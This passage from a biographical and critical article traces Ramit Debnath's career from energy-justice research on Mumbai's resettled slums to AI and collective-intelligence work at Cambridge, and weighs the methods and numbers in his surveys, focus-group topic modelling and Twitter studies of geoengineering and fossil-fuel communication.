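# Ramit Debnath: his career from energy research to AI and collective intelligence

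## Education, posts and present role

Ramit Debnath is an Indian engineer and computational social scientist at the University of Cambridge. He is an Associate Professor in the Department of Architecture and, since March 2026, Executive Director of the university's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), which aims to combine human and machine intelligence for public benefit. He also founded and directs Cambridge's Collective Intelligence and Design Group. He first studied smoke, heat and energy costs in poor Indian households. His research has since moved towards public debate about climate change and the design of AI for climate policy.

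Computational social science is the study of society with large datasets and methods such as text analysis and machine learning. A program might sort a million social media posts by theme, where an older study would have interviewed a few hundred people. Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, sometimes working with machines, to know or decide things that its members could not alone. For example, when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be closer than almost any single guess. Debnath applies this idea to climate policy. In his first-person Gates Cambridge biography, *Ramit Debnath*, he writes that he seeks "a data-driven, complex system-level understanding of barriers to climate action". In other words, he wants to know what keeps people and institutions from acting on climate change, how those obstacles reinforce one another, and where a policy could shift them.

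### Training in India and research at Stanford

Debnath grew up in the hilly north-east of India, where water-borne disease is common because the water system is poorly maintained. At 15 he worked on a water purification project that involved tests in the rivers near his home. It won the state and regional rounds of a competition and took him to the National Children's Science Congress. His interest in research dates from then, according to *Measuring well being in India’s urban slums* (2018), a profile by Gates Cambridge, the trust that runs the scholarship he later held.

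Debnath completed a bachelor's degree in electrical and electronics engineering at Sharda University in 2014. For his final-year thesis, he used low-cost ultrasonic sensors to monitor faults in farmers' pumps, and he found that he enjoyed technical work with a social use. His supervisor, who had studied at Cambridge, later influenced his thinking about moving to Britain.

He went straight from Sharda to the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay for a master's in technology and development, which he completed in 2016. Debnath told Priya (2024), in *Ramit Debnath*, a profile for the website Global Indian, that the course was about "using engineering to influence policy for sustainable development". His project concerned rural kitchens, many of which fill with smoke from firewood. He looked for a remedy in the design of the building and modelled different solutions on a computer. He used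 mixed methods, combining numerical and qualitative evidence. Gates Cambridge reported that the project gave him his modelling skills and a better understanding of how complicated poor households' arrangements are.

In 2016 and 2017 he worked as an urban-system researcher at IIT Bombay and spent part of the time at Stanford University, simulating conditions in Mumbai's slums. With colleagues in Stanford's civil and environmental engineering department, he put temperature and humidity sensors in 10 to 20 slum houses and collected readings for about three months. The team wanted to fit a simulation of indoor heat to those homes and then scale it up, eventually to the whole country. The sample was large enough to tune a model but too small to represent India's slums, so any national result would have depended heavily on the simulation's assumptions.

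A related project studied the high-rise blocks into which Mumbai had moved slum residents. The researchers measured air quality, air flow and temperature at every level of the buildings and mapped how often residents went to the doctor. People with less access to fresh air went more often, particularly for respiratory illness. This correlation may reflect other differences between the residents, but it gave Debnath the subject of his doctorate. In the same years he joined an international team studying globalisation and public health at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. He also attended a summer programme in engineering for development at ETH Zurich, where his team won first prize for a low-cost building material made with algae.

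### The Cambridge degrees and their funding

Debnath came to Cambridge for an MPhil, a one-year research master's, in engineering for sustainable development. Caltech's *Ramit Debnath* dates that degree to 2018 and his PhD to 2021. He began the doctorate in the Department of Architecture in autumn 2018, as a member of Churchill College, intending to define wellbeing for low-income slum dwellers in a way that included air quality and daylight. At Cambridge he came to see housing and energy as "a socio-cultural problem and not just an engineering problem", as he told Priya, and he began to study them as questions of justice. His thesis is about energy in slum rehabilitation housing.

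The Conversation, a news site for which academics write, lists the subject of Debnath's PhD as computational social science, while Gates Cambridge lists it as Architecture. Architecture was his department, and computational social science is a fair name for the methods he used there.

Biographies also differ on who funded his MPhil and PhD. Many, including several published by Cambridge departments, say that he received both degrees "as a Gates Scholar". The Gates Cambridge Scholarship is an award for students from outside the United Kingdom. But Gates Cambridge reported in its 2018 profile that he had won a Commonwealth Scholarship, a British award for students from Commonwealth countries, to do the MPhil. His MPhil department at Cambridge repeated this in *ESD Student featured in Gates Trust Research News*, but it took the text from Gates Cambridge, so this is not independent confirmation.

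The trust's own record largely settles which scholarship funded which degree. Gates Cambridge lists Debnath under a single award, "2018 PhD Architecture", although the biography beside that entry says the trust funded both his MPhil and his PhD. Two other biographies, including the Centre for Natural Material Innovation's *Dr Ramit Debnath*, call him "a Commonwealth and Gates Scholar". The Commonwealth Scholarship therefore paid for the MPhil and the Gates scholarship for the PhD, and the later biographies named only Gates.

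### Postdoctoral posts and Cambridge Zero

Around the end of his doctorate, Debnath held several posts at once. CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, listed him as a Laudes Foundation Research Associate while he was still a Gates Scholar. The Laudes Foundation is a philanthropic funder. The post was in the Centre for Natural Material Innovation, a group in the Department of Architecture. He was also a visiting scholar in the Energy Efficiency Division of the International Energy Agency, the intergovernmental body in Paris that analyses energy policy, where he studied the social side of digitalisation. At Cambridge's Minderoo Centre, he examined the environmental effects of online activity.

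He then became the first Cambridge Zero Fellow. The university created Cambridge Zero, its climate change initiative, in 2019 and planned a formal launch for late November, according to University of Cambridge's *Launch of the new Cambridge Zero website*. The initiative works mainly as a coordinator. It runs workshops for climate and nature researchers, organises funding calls, represents the university to governments, businesses and UN bodies, and tries to bring climate into teaching.

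Emily Shuckburgh has directed Cambridge Zero from the start. She trained as a mathematician, has a doctorate in atmospheric science, and spent a decade studying the polar oceans at the British Antarctic Survey before Cambridge recruited her in 2019. In October 2025 she became Chief Scientific Adviser to the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the University of Cambridge's *Emily Shuckburgh and Cambridge Zero*. She and Debnath ran a project in the Department of Computer Science and Technology on improving public understanding of climate action through social data, funded by the Quadrature Climate Foundation, according to the University of Cambridge. Debnath held a visiting post in that department, and Shuckburgh co-authored his 2023 paper on human and machine intelligence.

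He held the fellowship by 2022, when Cambridge Zero called him its Fellow in a report on a study of social media and emissions from buildings. The fellowship overlapped with the Laudes post, which by then also linked him to the Centre for Climate Repair in engineering and the Bennett Institute for Public Policy. That year he received an Enrichment Award from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and an award in the Google Cloud Climate Innovation Challenge. He was also leading part of a project with the UN Environment Programme on a decision-making system for sustainable building.

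In January 2022, Churchill College, where Debnath had been a student, appointed him a Postdoctoral By-Fellow, a fixed-term post for researchers, with the additional title of Sustainability Advocate. That post ended on 30 September 2023. The next day he became the college's Director of Studies in Design, overseeing the work of its students in the subject, according to Churchill College's *Dr Ramit Debnath*. He is still a Fellow there.

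### Assistant professor, and two research groups

Around the time of the change at Churchill, Debnath became University Assistant Professor in the Department of Architecture. His title in 2025 was Assistant Professor of Mathematics and Social Design, according to *Dr Ramit Debnath*, a profile from C2D3, Cambridge's centre for data-driven research. He leads the first-year mathematics and programming paper for the Design Tripos, Cambridge's undergraduate design degree, and teaches linear algebra and differential calculus in it. He also co-directs the MPhil in Architecture and Urban Studies and teaches AI for sustainability to master's students at CHIA.

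Debnath built his research team, the Collective Intelligence and Design Group, around this post. According to all the biographies, he founded and runs the group, and it is the base for most of the work on AI and climate described later. The biographies differ on his role at his other Cambridge laboratory, climaTRACES. His title is "Founding Director" in the University of Cambridge's current Architecture profile, "Co-director" in an older profile from the same department, and "Founder and Director" in the Cambridge Collective Intelligence & Design Group's *Dr Ramit Debnath*.

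Gates Cambridge's *The cost of ecological disaster* (2024), the best account of the laboratory's founding, names Debnath and Kamiar Mohaddes as the founders. Mohaddes is an economist at Cambridge Judge Business School who studies what climate change costs national economies. The two set up the laboratory in 2024 to give policymakers and businesses evidence on the cost of climate change and species loss, and to work out how to communicate it. CRASSH, which houses the laboratory, lists them as co-directors. The title "founding director" therefore applies equally to both men.

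The climaTRACES laboratory officially launched on 11 May 2024 with Al Gore, the former US vice-president. An early project with the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, compared the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of not cutting them, a question closer to Mohaddes's economics than to Debnath's earlier work. The laboratory has since run a weekly workshop series, largely on climate finance and economics. It is turning into a Centre for Space, Earth and Energy from autumn 2026, so the name climaTRACES may soon disappear from Debnath's list of posts.

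### Visiting posts at Caltech and Stanford

Debnath has been a Visiting Associate in Computational Social Science at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) since 2021, the year he finished his PhD. Caltech now lists the appointment as ending in 2026. An earlier entry, Caltech Library's *Debnath, Ramit*, gave 2024, so Caltech has extended it at least once. According to Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, he works there with Mike Alvarez, a professor of political and computational social science, on how people's social networks can help or hinder cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Alvarez co-wrote several of the studies of online climate debate.

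Debnath's visiting post led to the Caltech-Cambridge Climate and Social Intelligence Lab, which he co-leads from the Cambridge side. Researchers from the two universities meet regularly and share projects. On 5 November 2026, CHIA (2026) announced a three-year memorandum of understanding with Caltech's Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy that builds on the lab and adds plans for student exchanges.

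The Stanford role is more recent and looser. Stanford University's *Prof. Ramit Debnath* lists him as an Affiliate in Earth System Science at the Doerr School of Sustainability, where he co-leads the Stanford-Cambridge Inclusive Ordering Initiative. The initiative works on integrated assessment models, computer models that combine the economy, the energy system and the climate and help governments plan climate policy. It aims to bring systems thinking into these models, by considering how parts of a society affect one another, and to identify tipping points beyond which the world becomes more disorderly.

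The initiative started as one of three projects in the 2024–25 pilot year of a Stanford grant scheme for new partnerships. Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *External engagement* names Gabrielle Wong-Parodi of Stanford as principal investigator. The planned work consisted of a website, webinars, white papers and a two-day workshop to set a research agenda. These are first steps in building a network, not the work of an established research programme.

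### The Centre for Human-Inspired AI

CHIA opened in 2022. Its director, Anna Korhonen, is Professor of Natural Language Processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The British Academy elected her a Fellow in July 2026. At the launch she said the aim was to "put humans at the centre of every stage of AI development", from basic research to policymaking, as quoted in CHIA's *People at the heart of AI*. "Human-inspired" describes the Centre's method as well as its purpose. Its founders hold that better AI will need knowledge of how people think, create and live together, so they brought in psychologists, brain scientists, lawyers and musicologists as well as computer scientists and engineers. Debnath's group belongs to the sustainability theme, one of the Centre's nine research themes. The Centre also trains MPhil and PhD students, and welcomed its second cohort in October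 2026.

Google was the first company to fund CHIA. In October 2023 Cambridge announced a research agreement with Google and an unrestricted grant to CHIA (University of Cambridge, *Cambridge and Google partner to facilitate AI research*). The money supports research in fields including responsible AI, robotics, healthcare and climate change, and pays for PhD students from underrepresented groups. CHIA chooses which projects the grant supports, but a centre devoted to AI in the public interest still got its first outside support from one of the largest AI developers. It continues to seek corporate partners and donors.

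Debnath sat on the Centre's steering committee and then became Deputy Director. On 16 March 2026, the Centre announced that he would be Executive Director, with Korhonen remaining as Director (CHIA, 2026). The Executive Director helps deliver the Centre's strategic priorities and operations, and is responsible for partnerships, interdisciplinary projects and public engagement. In Gates Cambridge's *New executive role for Ramit Debnath* (2026), he spoke of technologies that "prioritise ethics, equity and environmental action". CHIA's *About Us* lists three co-directors and three associate directors as the rest of the leadership.

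Debnath is now an Associate Professor, though some pages from 2026, including both March announcements, call him an Assistant Professor. On 12 June Gates Cambridge (2026) reported that the university had promoted him to Associate Professor in Architecture within the previous month. Profiles that list him as both Assistant Professor and executive director were either written in the weeks between the two appointments or have not been updated.

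### Advice to government and the Energy Policy Research Group

Since 2025 or soon after, Debnath has advised the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which designs and pays state benefits and pensions, as a member of its Methods Advisory Group. This panel of independent experts supports the department's Chief Scientific Adviser and advises on how DWP's analysts gather and handle evidence, so the appointment draws more on his skill with data than on his views about climate.

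"Appointed member" would be more exact than "elected member", the term his biographies usually use. The recruitment pack from DWP (2025) describes a process more like a job application, in which the department sought up to eight members from universities and non-profit organisations. DWP later wrote that it had received many applications and, "after careful consideration", welcomed four new members, including Debnath.

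He is also Assistant Director of the Energy Policy Research Group at Cambridge Judge Business School, according to the Bennett School's *Dr Ramit Debnath*. He joined the group while finishing his doctorate. He is an associate editor of *Energy Research & Social Science* and *npj Climate Action*, both of which have published his papers. His research funders include two UK research councils, the Mastercard Foundation and the Minderoo Foundation. In 2018 he talked of starting a company in India to advise on housing for low-income settlements. The University of Cambridge has since listed him as co-founder of unitmode, a climate technology start-up.

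## Surveys and focus groups in resettled slums

In his doctoral thesis, *Contextualising energy justice in low-income built environment* (2021), Debnath asked why poor families can end up using more electricity, and paying more for it, after they move from a slum into formal housing. Its core is four journal papers, two based on household surveys and two on focus groups. Mumbai is the main study site.

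Slum rehabilitation housing is formal, often high-rise housing into which governments move people from slums. The Indian state of Maharashtra introduced it in 1995 to clear Mumbai's slums. A private developer who gets the consent of 70% of a slum's residents must build them free flats, and can use part of the land for expensive flats to sell. This gives developers an incentive to fit the free flats into as little land as possible. In Mumbai a family gets about 25 square metres, in tightly packed blocks that let in little daylight or fresh air. The government avoids having to evict or compensate anyone, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fixing India’s slum rehabilitation housing*.

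In the old single-storey slums, people cooked, washed clothes and met their neighbours outdoors. Many also earned money there, by tailoring or making garlands. The new blocks have almost no shared space, so daily life moves indoors and each family does the work alone, with its own appliances. *The quest for energy justice* (Debnath, 2019) quotes a resident who spent most of her time indoors watching television and missed "the community feeling". Hot, stuffy rooms add to the need for fans. The move does not raise the family's income, so any increase in the electricity bill strains its budget.

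Debnath treats this as a problem of distributive energy justice, or fairness in who gets energy services and who bears their costs. In his version, everyone is entitled to the minimum light, cooling and power needed for basic wellbeing. A family with a working electricity connection can still suffer an injustice if they are paying for someone else's decision, as when a badly designed building forces them to buy cooling that a better one would have made unnecessary.

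### The Mumbai household survey

Debnath wrote the first paper, published in *Energy Policy* in 2019, with Ronita Bardhan and Minna Sunikka-Blank of Cambridge's Department of Architecture. To explain how many appliances each household had bought since moving in, the team surveyed a stratified random sample of 1,224 households in four rehabilitation complexes, home to more than 6,000 families. The average was 2.26 appliances. Eight questions covered household practices, such as hours spent cooking and who decides on purchases. Four covered air, heat and hygiene in the flat, and six covered what mattered in choosing an appliance, such as brand or price.

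The households had owned 216 refrigerators before the move and had bought 532 since, so refrigerator ownership more than tripled. For washing machines, the figures were 89 and 251. Debnath notes that families had bought almost 72% of their refrigerators and 75% of their washing machines after moving. For some other appliances, though, he presents the share acquired after the move as a rise in ownership. For example, he reports a "100%" rise in air conditioners, which the University of Cambridge later repeated. The figure means only that every air conditioner in the sample arrived after the move. About 5% of households had one.

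To connect the answers, the researchers used a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once. The method has three steps:

1. The researcher groups questions that seem to reflect one underlying condition. No single question measures "household practices", so the model estimates a hidden score from the eight answers. It does the same for housing conditions and for appliance characteristics.
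2. The researcher draws arrows between the hidden scores and the outcome, one for each hypothesis. Here there were six. One ran from housing conditions to practices, for example, and another from practices to purchases.
3. Software looks for the strength of each arrow that brings the correlations implied by the model as close as possible to those in the survey.

The path coefficient from practices to purchases was 0.27. If it is standardised, as its size suggests, a household one standard deviation higher on the practices score bought about 0.4 more appliances. Housing conditions had a direct effect of −0.22 on purchases, which the paper interprets as families in worse flats buying more to make up for the discomfort.

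Housing could also affect purchases indirectly, through the other scores. The size of each indirect effect is found by multiplying the coefficients along its route. The route from housing to practices (0.16) and then to purchases (0.27) gives about 0.04, and adding the routes through appliance characteristics brings the total to roughly 0.075. The thesis prints this total as 0.75 and describes the indirect effect of housing as more significant than the direct one. The correct figure is a third of the size of the direct effect and has the opposite sign.

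The model fits the data well by the usual measures, but this shows only that its arrows are compatible with the correlations. Arrows pointing the other way might fit just as well. For example, a family may buy a washing machine because its laundry has moved indoors, or move its laundry indoors because it has bought a machine. The model also has no measure of income, which could affect both habits and purchases.

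Everyone in the survey had already moved, so the housing score compares residents' opinions of their present flats, not flats with slums. Information about life before the move came from memory, and the survey had no comparison group of families who had stayed behind. Because appliance ownership was growing across urban India at the time, researchers would need to follow both groups for several years to separate the effect of moving from changes over time.

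Some of the coding is also problematic. The practices score includes an item for "increase in energy intensive activities", which the team marked "yes" if a household had bought certain appliances since the move. Part of the link between practices and purchases therefore results from how the score was defined. For a question on comfort compared with the slum, the team coded "same" as 0, "less comfortable" as 1 and "more comfortable" as 2, so the values do not run in order from worse to better.

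In Gates Cambridge's *Energy bills of India’s poorest city dwellers set to rise* (2019), the researchers warned that planners' assumption that the poor will use little energy could threaten India's energy security. The survey gives good reason to doubt that assumption, but it cannot show how much more electricity to expect the poor to use, because it counted appliances as a stand-in for consumption.

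### A comparison with João Pessoa

The second paper (2020) compared 100 households in one Mumbai complex with 100 in João Pessoa, in north-east Brazil. The Brazilian authorities had built houses of one or two storeys on the site of the old settlement, so neighbours stayed together and could still use the street. Yet these households owned about twice as many appliances as those in Mumbai, including 111 refrigerators to Mumbai's 61. This fits poorly with the idea that losing shared space drives people to buy appliances, since João Pessoa had kept more of it. The paper suggests that appliances may be cheaper in Brazil, or that a special electricity tariff for poor households may help. Incomes in João Pessoa were also somewhat higher.

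Within each city, the researchers used a form of logistic regression designed for small samples to link missing neighbourhood features to ownership of particular appliances. Mumbai residents who lacked privacy had about 15 times the odds of owning an air conditioner. But air conditioners are rare in this housing, so the estimate probably depends on a handful of flats, and it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Most of the other significant results were also close to the threshold. The researchers reported one result backwards, linking poor walkability at night to higher ownership of clothes irons, although the odds ratio of 0.1 means lower ownership. They list generalisability as a limitation of the model.

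This paper also casts doubt on the most quoted number from the research, Debnath's statement that Mumbai households pay around 30–40% of their monthly income for electricity. The University of Cambridge and the Keynes Fund, which supports economics research at the university, both repeat the 40%. But the paper's table gives average bills of $6–10 a month and incomes of $70–140, so the average bill is between 4% and 14% of income. Residents did describe bills that came months late and all at once, and one of those could equal 40% of a month's income.

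### Deep-narrative analysis

In the second half of the thesis, Debnath turned to residents' own accounts. He developed a method called deep-narrative analysis, which combines topic modelling with close reading. Topic modelling finds recurring themes in a body of text by identifying words that tend to occur together. The close reading follows grounded theory, in which the researcher builds an explanation from the data instead of starting with a hypothesis to test.

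The first trial used a single focus group in Mumbai. Eleven women talked for an hour in Hindi about bills, appliances and their homes. A local contact brought friends to the discussion, moderated it and translated the transcript into English. From the transcript of about 9,000 words, the researchers removed common words such as "the" and "of", reduced the rest to their dictionary forms and treated each sentence as a separate document.

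They analysed these documents with Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a widely used form of topic modelling. LDA treats a topic as a list of words, each with a probability, and a document as a mixture of topics. The probability that a word appears in a document is the sum, over all topics, of the topic's share of the document multiplied by the word's probability within that topic. The algorithm takes only the words as input and infers the topics and mixtures that would best account for them. It ignores the order and meaning of the words. The researcher must set the number of topics in advance.

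The algorithm found seven topics in the Mumbai transcript, one of which had the leading words "bill" (with a probability of 0.080), "irregular" (0.025), "month" (0.022), "electricity" (0.019) and "high" (0.018). Debnath read this list as a complaint about high and irregular bills, and went back to the transcript for the passages behind it. One woman said that bills of 300–500 rupees had jumped to 2,000–5,000 in the month when a new company took over the local supply, and that they had come 15 days late. Two others also linked the problem to changes of company. The word "company" was not among the topic's leading words, so Debnath found this link by reading what the women had said. He concluded that administrative delays at the electricity companies were adding to residents' distress, and included better management of utilities in his policy recommendations.

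Other topics concerned more physical causes. Residents kept their windows shut to keep out rats and thieves, which made the rooms hot and increased the need for fans. Children had nowhere safe to play, so they stayed inside and watched television. Several women had borrowed from moneylenders to buy appliances, though one used her refrigerator to keep flowers fresh for sale at the morning market.

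### Mumbai, Rio de Janeiro and Abuja

The fourth paper applied the method to focus groups with 11 women in Mumbai, seven in Rio de Janeiro and seven in Abuja, Nigeria. The researchers chose women because they spend the most time in the home. They first pooled the transcripts to find shared problems, which Debnath calls zooming out, and then analysed each city separately.

Debnath, Bardhan and colleagues (2020) found poor building design, slow administration by utilities and high bills in Mumbai, Abuja and Rio, as reported in the working-paper version, *A deep-narrative analysis of energy cultures in slum rehabilitation housing*. Other costs differed by city. In Mumbai, families bought appliances partly because a permanent home had raised their aspirations. In Abuja, residents paid to repair appliances that were repeatedly damaged by power cuts and poor-quality supply. In Rio, richer households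 gave old, inefficient appliances to families who then had to pay to run them.

Because of these differences, a subsidy for efficient refrigerators might help in Rio but do little in Abuja, where an unstable power supply could ruin the new machines too. The study can identify problems worth investigating, but 25 participants in total are too few to estimate how common those problems are.

### How objective is the method?

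In his thesis abstract, Debnath writes that deep-narrative analysis can capture residents' accounts of injustice "objectively". He also told Gates Cambridge, in *Addressing energy injustice in the Global South* (2020), that its statistical basis makes the analysis "reverifiable and reproducible". These claims have some merit. Another researcher with the same transcript and settings could recover much the same word lists and could check whether an interpretation had ignored a prominent topic, which is harder with a purely personal reading.

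"Objectively" goes too far, because the analyst and the moderator made important choices before and after the algorithm ran. The Mumbai participants were the moderator's friends, and all belonged to the same self-help group. The discussion guide asked about bills, appliances, windows, cooking, open space and places for children to play. Six of the algorithm's seven topics closely match these prompts, so to that extent it was recovering the researchers' own questions. Only the topic of broken lifts was clearly new.

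The number of topics was also a judgement. One statistical measure gave seven as the best number and another gave 13. The authors chose seven because words began to repeat when there were more. Interpreting the topics required even more judgement. One topic grouped "lift", "lack" and "repair" with "watch" and "TV". Debnath inferred that broken lifts kept people from visiting friends, so they watched more television and used more electricity. One woman said, "the lifts don't work, so I am totally stuck in my second-floor living", but neither of the passages he quotes on the lifts mentions television.

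A convincing test would compare the method's conclusions with those of independent readers given the same transcript. The 2020 paper offered the Mumbai case and a map of vocabulary shared by two research literatures. The map shows that the two fields cover similar topics, but not that combining their methods reduces bias.

The authors were more cautious in the body of the paper than in the abstract of the thesis. They wrote that the combination "may reduce" bias, that the analyst needs to understand the context clearly, and that relying too much on the probabilities can weaken the analysis. They also noted that most topic modelling uses very large collections of text, and that how it behaves on small ones remains a research gap. The samples were also limited, as women over 60 tended not to take part, and translation may have changed some meanings.

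The same abstract ends by proposing a way of "integrating local collective intelligence in just policy design". Debnath wrote this in May 2021, before his posts in AI, so his interest in combining human knowledge with computing came out of his housing research. At this stage residents supplied the knowledge, but the published procedure has no step at which they check or correct the researcher's interpretation of it.

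### Who did the work

According to the contribution statements in the thesis, Debnath did most of the work on all four papers, including the design, software, analysis and first drafts. Sunikka-Blank, a senior lecturer in architecture, supervised the doctorate and helped edit each paper. Koen Steemers was Debnath's adviser but not a co-author. Kamiar Mohaddes, the economist with whom Debnath later founded climaTRACES, reviewed and edited the two focus-group papers. Sarah Darby of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, whom Debnath thanks as a "far-away mentor", also reviewed and edited both. Local collaborators helped collect the data in Brazil and Nigeria.

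Bardhan edited all four papers and helped gather the focus-group material. The University of Cambridge credits her with the large Mumbai survey, which it says covered 1,244 households, but the survey paper's contribution statement lists only Debnath under data collection. She was then Cambridge's lecturer in sustainability in the built environment and had begun studying Mumbai's rehabilitation blocks after moving to the city in 2014. She was first author of the study of fresh air and doctor visits that gave Debnath his doctoral subject.

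Her measurements are stronger evidence for the physical side of his argument than residents' ratings. In one flat, her sensors recorded 37°C when it was 10 degrees cooler outside. Her cooking experiments found that the buildings could trap particulate pollution for up to two and a half hours. She has called for an exhaust fan in every home, better natural ventilation and public space. Soon after she published several papers in 2017, the government raised the minimum flat size from 22 to 30 square metres, though the timing alone does not show that her work led to the change.

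### Later evidence

Another team, Gupta, Sarkar and colleagues, ran the best later test in *Evaluating energy inefficiency in energy-poor households in India* (2025). They surveyed both slums and rehabilitation housing in Mumbai, which gave them the comparison group that the 2019 study lacked. They estimated the least electricity that a household with given characteristics could reasonably use, and measured how far actual use exceeded it. Average efficiency was 83% in rehabilitation housing and 91% in slums, so resettled households could in principle save about 17% of their electricity and slum households about 9%. Households that used refrigerators, washing machines, irons and air conditioners for longer tended to waste more.

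This fits Debnath's account of households relying more on appliances after resettlement. It does not show whether the move caused the change, because the two groups were different families and an efficiency score does not measure what a household pays for electricity. Gupta and colleagues note that energy-poor households often avoid running cooling devices to save money. Counting appliances, as the 2019 survey did, may therefore overstate people's electricity use and miss the discomfort they put up with.

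The Keynes Fund backed a project to collect the data the thesis most needed, on household energy spending in Mumbai's rehabilitation blocks, and to examine the developers' incentives. Debnath co-wrote every paper the Fund lists under the project. None of them is about household energy spending, and several use tweets or national heat data instead.

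## Large public datasets on climate debate and heat

Debnath began applying his text methods to public material before he finished his doctorate. In 2020 he and Bardhan used topic modelling to study India's policy response to COVID-19. In 2021 they and David Reiner, who studies energy and technology policy at Cambridge Judge Business School, examined social media posts about electric cars in the United States. Until 2021 most of his talks were about energy in slums. In 2022 he spoke at Twitter's London headquarters on computational social science for climate action, according to the Collective Intelligence and Design Group's list of talks.

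Debnath's focus groups produced long answers from 25 women, whom a moderator could question about their homes and bills. His Twitter (now X) data consisted of hundreds of thousands of short posts, which suited statistical methods far better, but he could not ask the people who wrote them for more detail. His subject also widened. In a University of Cambridge profile, he writes that he studies "information feedback loops that can affect social tipping points", meaning talk that reinforces itself until a society changes course.

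The Quadrature-funded project with Shuckburgh ran in 2022–23 and also had support from Cambridge Zero, according to the Collective Intelligence and Design Group's *Funded Projects*. Cambridge's Centre for Climate Repair, which researches ways to cool the planet, funded a 2021 project on attitudes to solar geoengineering.

Benjamin Sovacool and R. Michael Alvarez co-authored both the 2022 study of social media and emissions from buildings and the geoengineering study that followed with Debnath. Sovacool is an energy policy scholar with posts at Boston University, Sussex and Aarhus, and Alvarez is Debnath's host at Caltech.

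### Geoengineering and conspiracy theories

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Debnath, Reiner and colleagues (2023), in *Conspiracy spillovers and geoengineering*, collected 814,924 English-language tweets and retweets from 2009 to 2021 that contained the hashtag #geoengineering. They analysed them in four ways:

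- A dictionary that links English words to emotions gave each tweet its emotional content. The researchers grouped joy, trust and optimism as positive, anger, fear, disgust and sadness as negative, and surprise and anticipation as neutral.
- A word-embedding model, which learns which words tend to appear near one another, showed what people associated with "chemtrails". This is the false belief that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals sprayed on purpose.
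- Google's Perspective software gave each tweet a toxicity score from 0 to 1, an estimate of how likely a reader is to find it toxic.
- A network linked hashtags that appeared in the same tweet, with separate networks for tweets that also carried #uk, #usa, #india or #sweden.

Researchers who study energy disputes use the word "spillover" when a controversy in one place feeds another elsewhere. Debnath and his co-authors extended the word to conspiracy theories and used the hashtag networks to measure this spillover. They scored each hashtag by its eigenvector centrality, which is high when the hashtag often appears with others that score highly. If A_ij is the number of tweets containing both hashtags i and j, the scores x satisfy λx_i = Σ_j A_ij x_j, where λ is a constant for the whole network.

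The chemtrails hashtag was central in all four networks, with scores from about 0.37 for India to 0.68 for Sweden. It was connected to hashtags about the "deep state", QAnon and opposition to vaccines in the American network, and to hashtags about China, Pakistan and "weather warfare" in the Indian one.

Twitter activity peaked at nearly 8,000 posts a day after the April 2017 launch of SCoPEx, a Harvard project to test particles in the stratosphere, partly funded by Bill Gates. The balance of emotion in the posts turned from positive to negative, then became more positive after announcements about how to govern the technology. The authors concluded that geoengineering research should be more open and involve the public.

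The networks show which subjects people put in the same tweet, but not whether one belief led to another or in what order people came to hold them. The country networks are also weak evidence about those countries, because only about 5% of the users who tweeted with #sweden were in Sweden, and about 13% of those using #india were in India. Debnath and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of #geoengineering tweets came from accounts in the United States. Their claim that users in India and Sweden see geoengineering as a "western influence" is therefore based largely on what people elsewhere wrote about those countries.

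A tweet can be toxic without opposing geoengineering. One of the most toxic posts listed for Sweden insults the protesters and calls the balloon experiment harmless. One listed for India is evidently about a computer game in which India launched nuclear weapons because the player used aerosol geoengineering.

The paper reports R² values of 10.02, 8.12 and 7.19 for the links between Twitter activity and negative emotion or toxicity. These figures need correcting, because R² is the share of variation that a relationship explains and cannot exceed 1. If they are percentages, the links are weak, and tweet volume explains about a tenth of the variation or less.

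A companion study also conflicts with one of the main findings Debnath and his co-authors reported, that conspiracy theories became more prevalent over time. *Attention, sentiments and emotions towards emerging climate technologies on Twitter* (Müller-Hansen, Repke and colleagues, 2023, including Debnath and Sovacool) found, in a keyword search of 1.5 million tweets on 15 climate technologies, that the share of conspiracy-related tweets had tended to fall since about 2016. The first study mainly tracked how often words occurred and what appeared near them. Share is the better measure of prevalence, because a growing conversation could produce more mentions of chemtrails even as their share fell.

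The companion study found conspiracy keywords in 30% of general geoengineering tweets and 16% of those about solar methods. These are low estimates, because the search caught only about two-thirds of the tweets that human readers had marked as conspiratorial. The share was 0.15% for methods that remove greenhouse gases from the air, also called negative emissions technologies. That fits poorly with the title of Debnath's 2023 MIT talk, which described conspiracy spillovers as "shaping public attitudes towards negative emissions technologies".

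The title also equates tweets with attitudes. People who add #geoengineering to a post chose to join a particular argument, some accounts may be automated, and a dictionary of emotions cannot detect sarcasm. Debnath and his colleagues acknowledge most of this and recommend surveys of representative samples. The tweets are good evidence of what someone searching for geoengineering on Twitter would have seen, which matters to scientists planning an experiment, but they cannot show how many people believe in chemtrails.

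### Who leads the conversation about climate?

Later in 2023 Debnath turned from studying the public to studying organisations, working with Danny Ebanks, Kamiar Mohaddes, Thomas Roulet and Alvarez. In *Do fossil fuel firms reframe online climate and sustainability communication?* (Debnath, Ebanks et al., 2023), they tracked the official Twitter accounts of eight fossil fuel companies, including ExxonMobil, Shell and BP, from 2014 to 2021, and compared the companies with 14 campaigning and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as Greenpeace, and eight intergovernmental bodies, such as the UN Environment Programme. The dataset held 668,826 tweets.

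The researchers first sorted the tweets into 30 topics with a form of topic modelling that also estimates whether the tone is positive, negative or neutral. They then used vector autoregression, a method for several series of data that may affect one another over time. For each topic, the model has roughly this form:

y_t = c + A₁y_(t−1) + … + A_p y_(t−p) + Bw_t + e_t

Here y_t records how much each group discussed the topic on day t, along with the companies' average stock return. The term w_t records droughts, storms, wildfires and extreme temperatures, c is a constant, and e_t is the part of y_t that the model doesn't explain. The matrices A₁ to A_p show how well each group's past tweets predict the others' later ones. The researchers used these estimates to simulate a jump in one group's attention to a topic and calculate how the others would respond.

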